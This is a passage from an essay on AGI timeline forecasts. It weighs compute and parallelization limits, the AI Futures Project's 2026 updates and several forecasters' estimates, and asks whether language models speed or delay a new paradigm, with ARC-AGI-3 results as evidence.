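Algorithmic progress may also depend on training compute, since some methods work much better in large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite one set of estimates in which better algorithms bring a yearly gain of 1.5 times for small models and 2.5 times for the largest ones. If that pattern holds, a company with much better algorithms might have to wait for bigger computers before it could use them. But researchers may have found methods suited to large models because those were the models they were building.

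*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates how much a slowdown in compute growth could delay AI progress. It assumes that growth in compute drives algorithmic progress, and uses OpenAI's own projection of its future computing power. Under these assumptions, models reach a time horizon of one month, at 80 per cent reliability, seven years later than a simple extension of the trend implies. The calculation excludes runaway improvement from software alone, so it isn't evidence against that possibility.

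Revenue from better models could loosen some of these limits by paying for more computers and data. This process is slower than copying a program, because somebody has to build the data centres. METR's note concludes that the evidence for any one bottleneck is not overwhelming, and that an "extended and rapid acceleration" remains possible.

### Work that has to happen in order

Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, thinks forecasts usually leave out another limit. Most assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, no matter how many there already are. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Trammell imagines engineers trying to double the productivity of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could do this in the next ten minutes, because they would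 have to find an improvement, install it, test it and repeat this several times.

AI research is also hard to parallelize, for two reasons. Some steps in a training run must happen in sequence, so more chips allow more runs at once but don't shorten any of them. And researchers have to divide up the work, avoid repeating one another and combine what they find. Trammell calls whatever makes this possible "parallelization technology". Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents is an example.

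What happens once AI does all the research depends on how quickly this technology improves. If it keeps up with the growing number of AI researchers, the usual forecasts stand. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than AI as a whole, there is still an explosion, but a slower one. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it.

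Copies of a model can share code, logs and everything they have learned so far, so they should be easier to coordinate than people. But they also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr together might have got further in quantum mechanics, and sooner, than a hundred copies of Einstein.

Trammell is writing about full automation, but a person who supervises many agents faces a similar limit. Suppose a project needs 12 experiments of one month each, and each result determines the next experiment. The project takes a year even with a thousand agents, unless they can shorten an experiment, predict its result well enough to skip it, or prepare for several possible results at once. If key ideas depend on earlier key ideas, as Benson-Tilsen argues, the search for them could be sequential in the same way. Nobody has measured how far this limit applies to AI research.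 To measure it, Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, for a fixed time.

### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to combine these effects in a single simulation, introduced in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). In the simulation, AI first automates coding, then acquires research taste, and then may improve itself very quickly. The group's main milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, reached when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up AI, even if it could replace the AI with the best people in the world. A later milestone, AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks, is close to AGI in the demanding sense, apart from physical work.

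In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts five days after METR's assessment appeared. They calculated that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times its historical pace. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of such a speedup by November below 4 per cent. In response, all of them moved their forecasts for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher to 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development.

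They estimated that date in several ways. Extending the recent growth in models' research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Staff estimates of how much AI helps their work imply mid-2028, if the growth continues at a constant rate. The group also kept only the runs of its simulation in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026, and the median date in those runs was February 2027. Also requiring a speedup of only 1.2 times in May made the date later, because it ruled out many of the fastest runs.

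The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods use the same few measurements from Anthropic. Keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate also assumes that the estimate is right. When a model gives an observation less than a 4 per cent chance, either the model or the observation may be wrong. Suppose METR's method would produce a figure this high 80 per cent of the time if the speedup were real, and 15 per cent of the time if it were not. Somebody who had thought there was a 4 per cent chance that the speedup was real should then raise that to only about 18 per cent. Lifland and colleagues evidently trust METR's figure more than that, or their old model less, and they discuss several ways the model may be wrong. They also published quickly and warned that their calculations might contain errors.

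Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's members, has moved his dates back and forth as the evidence changed. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, during 2025 his median for AGI moved from 2027 at the start of the year to 2028 by February and the end of 2029 by August. By August 2026 he gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and three months later he expected one in 2027.

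### The forecasts

In November 2026, other forecasters also moved their dates earlier. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, says that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects it by 2030, because he thinks automated AI research will produce many years of progress in one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with moving forecasts earlier and says people should have made many of these changes months before. But he warns that some are overreacting, and that small changes in the rate of acceleration can move the date a lot.

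Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, remained more doubtful, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. Patel hosted a debate between Erdil and Kokotajlo, and reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) that the two agreed on more than he expected.

These forecasts concern different milestones, so the percentages in the table are not directly comparable.

| Forecaster | What is supposed to happen | By when | Probability |
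|---|---|---|---|
| Demski, as Benson-Tilsen reports him in 2025 | A general intelligence that rapidly improves itself | 2029 | About 50% |
| Demski, as Benson-Tilsen reports him in 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 60% |
| Benson-Tilsen, 2025 | AGI from the large companies' current work | 2030 | Under 4% |
| Lifland and colleagues, 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | End of 2027 | 35–65% |
| Mowshowitz, 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher | End of 2027 | Somewhat under 50% |
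| Kokotajlo, 2026 | Runaway improvement to beyond any human expert | End of 2028 | Over 50% |
| Erdil, 2026 | Runaway improvement to beyond any human expert | End of 2028 | About 20% |

Demski held these odds when he entered the debate, and later lowered them to about 30 per cent. He expected the yearly chance to drop sharply after 2030, because spending on computers could not keep growing at the same rate. If nothing dramatic had happened by then, he would also take that as evidence against the current paradigm.

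Tsvi Benson-Tilsen thought even a 15 per cent chance of AGI by 2030 was too high, though less strange than 60 per cent. His own estimate, which covers only what OpenAI and similar companies are doing, was under 4 per cent but well above a tenth of a per cent. It depends more on his view of the companies' ideas than on any estimate of how fast they work. Someone who thinks the companies lack the right ideas would double or triple a very small chance after reading METR's assessment, but it would still be small.

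Cotra's naive extrapolation gives the shortest wait. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, it implies superintelligence within a year, which would be by about November 2027. That conclusion depends on every step in her calculation of a tenfold speedup, and on the acceleration continuing to compound. She stresses that the speedup could plausibly be substantially more or less than tenfold.

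## Whether faster work on language models helps if AGI needs a different design

Benson-Tilsen asked Demski, "If you work on not-the-thing 3x faster, so what?" One answer is that different kinds of AI research have much in common. The companies that build language models also produce programming tools, computing clusters and trained engineers, which researchers pursuing another AGI design could use. Some of these resources could bring AGI closer even if the models never did any research.

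### What could carry over

Help with coding carries over most easily to a different design. Someone testing a new learning algorithm may even gain more from it than a researcher at an AI company, because work on an untried design usually starts with very small experiments. If the 60-day project described earlier needed no large experiments and only two days of small ones, it would take 37 days. Coding ten times faster would cut that to 19 days, making the project 1.9 times as fast, compared with 1.4 times for the original project. But if the design were so unusual that a model could only halve the coding time, the project would be only about 1.4 times as fast.

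Computing clusters help if the new design needs a lot of computing and suits the same chips. GPUs are good at doing many multiplications at once, but they would be much less useful for a method that works in a long series of small steps, each of which needs the result of the one before.

Money and people can also move to the new design once investors and researchers believe in it. An engineer who has trained large language models knows how to run big experiments and tell a real improvement from a bug, and much of that skill would apply to any large network.

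Finally, the new system could contain a language model, perhaps to supply knowledge or suggest what to try next. Work on language models would then have been work on part of AGI. People disagree most about this possibility.

### A brain-like algorithm

Very little of the work on language models would carry over to the AGI design that Steven Byrnes expects. Byrnes is a physicist who now works on AGI safety at the Astera Institute, a research nonprofit. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that AGI will probably use a learning algorithm like the brain's, which nobody has yet worked out.

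Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer. He describes it as about 100 million copies of roughly the same circuit, which start out random and learn from experience. The design of the whole brain has to fit in the genome, so it can't be very complicated. Yet the brain allowed people to invent farming, science and rockets, none of which evolution had prepared them for. He concludes that a fairly simple method for general intelligence exists, and that language models don't have it.

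Byrnes thinks language models get most of their abilities from imitating people. In a 2026 interview on Liron Shapira's podcast *Doom Debates*, he illustrated the limits of this with a thought experiment. People invented language, science and the world economy over thousands of years, with nobody to teach them. He doubts that millions of language models sealed in a data centre for as long would do anything similar. A model can keep a new idea in the text it is working on, but he thinks it would have to keep changing its own weights (the adjustable numbers in the network) to build a whole new field, with no human writing on the subject to learn from.

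Byrnes expects language models to help people find the brain-like algorithm, but only in the way earlier research tools did. He compares them to Google and PyTorch, a widely used library for programming neural networks. He expects anything else that carries over from work on language models to matter little. He guesses that one gaming GPU, rather than a cluster, would be enough to train a human-level AGI of this kind. He also thinks that once the new design did anything impressive, researchers would reach superintelligence within about two years, with at most about 30 person-years of work.

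If Byrnes is right, nearly all the time before AGI will be spent finding the algorithm, probably by experimenting with toy models. Large clusters would save almost no time, and even instant engineering once the algorithm is found would save two years at most. He estimated the whole wait at "probably 5 to 25 years" from 2025, while stressing that nobody knows. Language models could therefore shorten the wait a great deal only by speeding up the search for the algorithm.

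A commenter on the essay found this reassuring. The commenter argued that people expect AGI soon because language models have done so well. If the models won't become AGI, expecting it soon means expecting them to invent the next paradigm, which would presumably require them to outdo human researchers first. Neuroscience is an old field, and its researchers still haven't found the brain's core algorithm.

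Someone replied that cheaper computing is a separate reason to expect progress. By one rough estimate, a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime. Running that many on rented computers cost around $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 by 2030, which would let many more groups run experiments on that scale. The person replying thought this justified at most about a 25 per cent chance of AGI within ten years. The first commenter asked why a lifetime was the right measure, when evolving the brain had taken vastly more data.

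Both seem to overlook that a model can shorten a search without finishing it alone. In his essay, Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis, which had a million-dollar prize and no proof, to show that a simple idea can stay hidden for a long time despite large rewards. Seventeen months later, Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis. Claude contributed far more to that search than PyTorch or Google could have, although the search had an exactly stated goal, unlike the one Byrnes describes.

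### Estimating the wait for the next paradigm

Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, assumes for the sake of argument that language models can't become AGI, and asks how much longer AGI would then take. Alexander, a blogger who often writes about AI, starts with a list of the advances behind today's models:

- neural networks in the 1950s
- networks with several layers in 1967
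- modern deep learning, which uses many layers, in 2010
- the transformer in 2017
- training on people's judgements in 2022
- written-out reasoning in 2024

He treats the list as a family tree and asks where the branch leading to AGI splits off. Many critics of language models accept deep learning but think research took a wrong turn with the transformer. In their view, AGI requires one new advance about as important as the transformer. Others think it requires something as important as deep learning itself.

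Alexander estimates the wait using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so he expects an equally important advance in about nine more years. He expects an advance as important as deep learning in about 16 years. He gives each a 25 per cent chance of coming much sooner, in about three and five years respectively.

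He then argues that companies could use the new paradigm quickly. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, but most of that time went into scaling up, and the companies now have the computers for that. He doesn't expect them to risk much on new paradigms while language models keep improving. If the models stopped improving, he thinks, the companies would spend a few confused months trying out existing proposals, and then progress would continue from where it had left off.

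#### Testing the rule

Alexander's figures fit a simple formula. If the last advance of the right size is *a* years old, the chance that the next one comes within *t* years is

*t* / (*t* + *a*)

If today is a random moment in the gap between two advances, there is a 25 per cent chance that we are in the last quarter of the gap, when at least three times as many years have passed as remain. The transformer came out nine years ago, so there would be a 25 per cent chance that the next advance is at most three years away.

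| AGI needs an advance as big as | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written-out reasoning (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 71% |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 36% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 24% |
| Networks with several layers (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 8% |

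We can test the rule by applying it to the past. Alexander's dates leave a 43-year gap between advances, from 1967 to 2010. Suppose somebody had used the rule every year during that gap to name a period with a 25 per cent chance of containing the next advance. The forecasts would have been wrong every year from 1968 to 1999 and right every year from 2000 to 2009. About a quarter of them would have been right, which matches the 25 per cent chance.

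But the rule would do equally well on a gap of any length, because the last quarter is always a quarter of the gap, so passing the test is not evidence about AI. The rule is reasonable when we know almost nothing, and it gives a reason to doubt anyone who is sure that a new paradigm is decades away. It can still be badly wrong in a particular case. In 1976, nine years after the 1967 advance, it would have given the same 25 per cent chance of another within three years, but the actual wait was 34 years.

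The table also shows that the chance of getting the missing advance within five years ranges from 8 to 71 per cent, depending on the size of the advance. People who disagree about how deep the missing ideas are will therefore get very different answers from the same rule.

A new paradigm may also fail to produce AGI. By the critics' account, the transformer was a great advance that didn't lead to AGI. If one in three advances of that size would be enough, the 25 per cent chance within three years falls to about 8 per cent. If AGI needs two such advances, and they arrive independently, it falls to about 6 per cent.

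In his calculation, Alexander treats help from language models only as a reason to expect the next paradigm sooner than the rule implies. He thinks later advances are harder to find, but that growth in the number of researchers usually makes up for this, and that AI will soon add to that number. He doesn't estimate the size of the effect.

His point about computers is easier to put into numbers. Suppose a new paradigm takes nine years to find, and existing clusters cut the time needed to scale it up from five years to one. AGI then arrives after ten years instead of 14, even if no language model took part in the research. The clusters wouldn't speed up the scaling of Byrnes's algorithm, because it would run on so few computers.

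### Whether language models have held AGI back

François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the ARC-AGI tests, thinks language models have delayed AGI. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024, he said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by "probably like 5-10 years".

Chollet's two reasons were that OpenAI had led the big companies to stop publishing their best research, and that the excitement about language models had "sucked the oxygen out of the room". He said that about a thousandth as many people worked on AI in 2015 and 2016, yet progress was faster because they explored more directions. Mike Knoop, who runs the ARC Prize contest with Chollet, added that the reports on GPT-4 and Gemini left out the technical details, even though those companies had got the transformer through open publication.

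Chollet's own figure weakens the second reason. If the field is a thousand times larger, one in a thousand AI researchers working on something other than language models would be as many people as the entire field had in 2015. Other approaches could therefore have more people than before even if nearly all the growth went to language models. But those people have to compete with rich companies for staff and GPUs, and can't learn from results the companies keep secret.

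Research effort doesn't seem to follow what researchers believe about AGI. *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* (Bouchard, 2025) cites a survey by AAAI, a scientific society for AI, in which 76 per cent of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Yet in the *Doom Debates* interview, Byrnes called reinforcement learning, the branch of AI he considers closest to the brain, "kind of a forgotten backwater these days". He meant systems that learn mostly by trial and error from the start, not language models trained to reason.

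Byrnes also argues that the imbalance might last, because a new design gets little attention or money until it can do something language models can't, and each better model makes that harder. Alexander similarly says the big companies won't risk pursuing new paradigms while the old one works. If language models stop improving, he expects the companies to switch to a new paradigm within months, whereas Byrnes thinks the crucial work will happen in small groups that hardly anyone is watching.

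Some people have left to try other designs. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has advised students who want to build the next generation of AI not to work on language models. In late 2025 he left Meta to start a company that takes a different approach, and Chollet has started such a company too. The success of language models may have made it easier for well-known critics like them to raise money, since investors now take AGI seriously.

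Chollet didn't explain how he reached his estimate of five to ten years, but a delay that long would matter. Suppose AGI would have taken 20 years from 2024, and diverting effort to language models added seven, for a total of 27. If language models make that work 1.4 times as fast, it takes a little over 19 years, so the two effects almost cancel out. With a larger speedup or a smaller diversion, language models would bring AGI closer, while a smaller speedup or a larger diversion could mean they delay it. If AGI turned out to contain a language model, much less of the effort spent on language models would count as a diversion.

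### Keeping a language model or starting afresh

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Chollet proposed a hybrid that keeps neural networks but is built around program search, in which a computer tries short programs until one fits the examples it is given. This can work from one or two examples, but the number of possible programs grows extremely fast with program length. With 20 possible operations at each of eight steps, there are about 26 billion programs. If a neural network can pick out three likely operations at each step, only 6,561 remain. Chollet's design uses the network for this kind of intuition and the search for reasoning.

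Ryan Greenblatt made a more general case for hybrids in reply to *Foom & Doom 1*. He argued that the first versions of any new paradigm will be weak, so developers will probably combine them with language models and run them on very large clusters. He expects such a system to automate much of AI research at least a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU.

Byrnes replied that imitation would interfere with learning. In his example, Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, so she asks him what he means. Byrnes thinks she would learn less if part of her brain made her repeat Bob's words whenever the same situation came up. Greenblatt answered that people do learn by imitation, and that a machine could do more of it because it can take in far more human writing.

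Another commenter, who had built models of the basal ganglia (structures deep in the brain that help to select actions), thought language models already resemble the cortex. On this view, AGI would be "some extra stuff stapled to an LLM", and the extra stuff would do the work of the brain's deeper regions. So people who reason from how the brain works can disagree about whether a language model is most of what AGI needs or none of it.

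Richard Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, wants to start again without language models. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, he said that they learn what a person would say rather than what will happen, and have no goal that would make one action better than another. He wants systems that learn from their own experience for as long as they run. Patel suggested using a language model as the starting point. Sutton replied that starting with human knowledge needn't be a mistake in principle, but has always turned out badly in practice because researchers get attached to that knowledge.

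LeCun's alternative is a world model, which learns to predict an abstract description of what will happen next. It leaves out details that nobody could foresee, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree. A system with this model can predict the results of several actions and choose the best. LeCun has said that human-level AI would take five to ten years "if everything goes great".

The history of computer Go offers some support to both camps. The version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 had first learned to imitate human games. The next year, DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing itself and became much stronger, as Sutton would expect. But the version that started with human games reached the top human level first. If AGI develops the same way, language models could bring the first one closer even if later ones don't use them. However, Go has exact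 rules and a clear winner, and without those a system has no easy way to learn from scratch.

### A limit that did not last

ARC-AGI-3, the newest of Chollet's tests, is a good way to check whether language models have the limits that critics describe. It consists of simple video games without instructions. The player gets a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of possible actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*), and has to work out what the objects are, how they behave and how to win. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with how many a person takes when playing for the first time.

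When the test came out in March 2026, Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models* reported that Chollet meant it to expose how badly current models handled new situations. At first, the test did expose this weakness. The standard-setup scores below are for games that the ARC Prize foundation, which runs the test, doesn't publish.

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | With the developer's own memory tools |
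|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The September results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's tools also keep the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and compress the record of a long game. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score with such tools.

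Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, is only partly right to credit the harness, the software around the model. Better memory tools account for the last 37 points, but GPT-6 Astra scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol in the standard setup, without those tools.

Still, Zeng and colleagues had shown in July how much the software around a model can raise its score. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13 per cent on the published games in the usual setup and 95 per cent with their harness, which did not change the model. The harness makes the model write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. The comparison favours the harness a little, because when a game went badly they reran it at a higher setting and kept the better score. Developers can also adjust a harness to suit games they have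 already seen. Neither advantage seems likely to explain a rise of 82 points.

#### Whether it took a new paradigm

In 2024 Chollet called language models "an off-ramp on the path to AGI". He said that a trained network could generalise only to things close to its training data, and that going further needed "a different type of model". In his 2025 talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, he made the narrower claim that large-scale pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, "has plateaued on true generalization". This leaves open the possibility that later stages of training could do better.

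ARC Prize had also expected AI to need many more actions than people, even in games it could solve. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public for comparison. With OpenAI's tools and at its highest setting, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. In a post that Chollet reviewed before publication, ARC Prize called the model "meaningful progress towards generalization". That is hard to reconcile with the view that language models lead away from AGI.

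Part of Chollet's prediction arguably came true. A language model that writes, tests and revises programs is close to the hybrid he described, in which the model supplies the intuition. But he expected a separate search system to do most of the reasoning. In the main tests, GPT-6 Astra had no tool for running programs and did the reasoning itself, using a compact notation it made up for each game's objects and rules. Whether or not this counts as a new paradigm, language-model companies reached it by improving what they already had.

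Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a similar case from the ARC Prize contest, where entries have to run without internet access on limited hardware. Frieder used a freely available language model, compressed to fit on a single graphics card. As it played, the model kept files of the rules it had confirmed, the guesses it had ruled out and the scripts it might need again. It scored 76 per cent on the contest's public leaderboard. Frieder attributes the score to many separate choices in design and training rather than a single breakthrough. Demski would expect this, since he thinks researchers can keep fixing weaknesses one at a time. The case also suggests that effort goes into improving language models even on the ARC puzzles, which Chollet created to push researchers towards new ideas.

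The games are a narrow test, however. ARC Prize does not consider GPT-6 Astra an AGI, and points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. The games are also short enough for notes to hold everything a player needs to learn, whereas Byrnes's objection is about people who spend months or years developing new concepts and then use those to develop others. GPT-6 Astra lost more than a third of its score when it could not keep its hidden reasoning between turns, so memory matters even in a short game. Better software solved that problem, but might not be enough for years of work on a new science.

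In the *Doom Debates* interview, Byrnes admitted that he was somewhat surprised by how much language models could do, and that he had been wrong to say they would "plateau". He said chess programs haven't plateaued either, since they keep getting better at chess. He still thinks language models have permanent weaknesses. To look for one, he imagined spending a year inventing a complicated and very unusual programming language and putting none of it online. He guessed that Claude Code would be worse at using it than he would. A longer test, in which the model also had to keep extending the language for months, would test his real objection more directly than any game in ARC-AGI-3.
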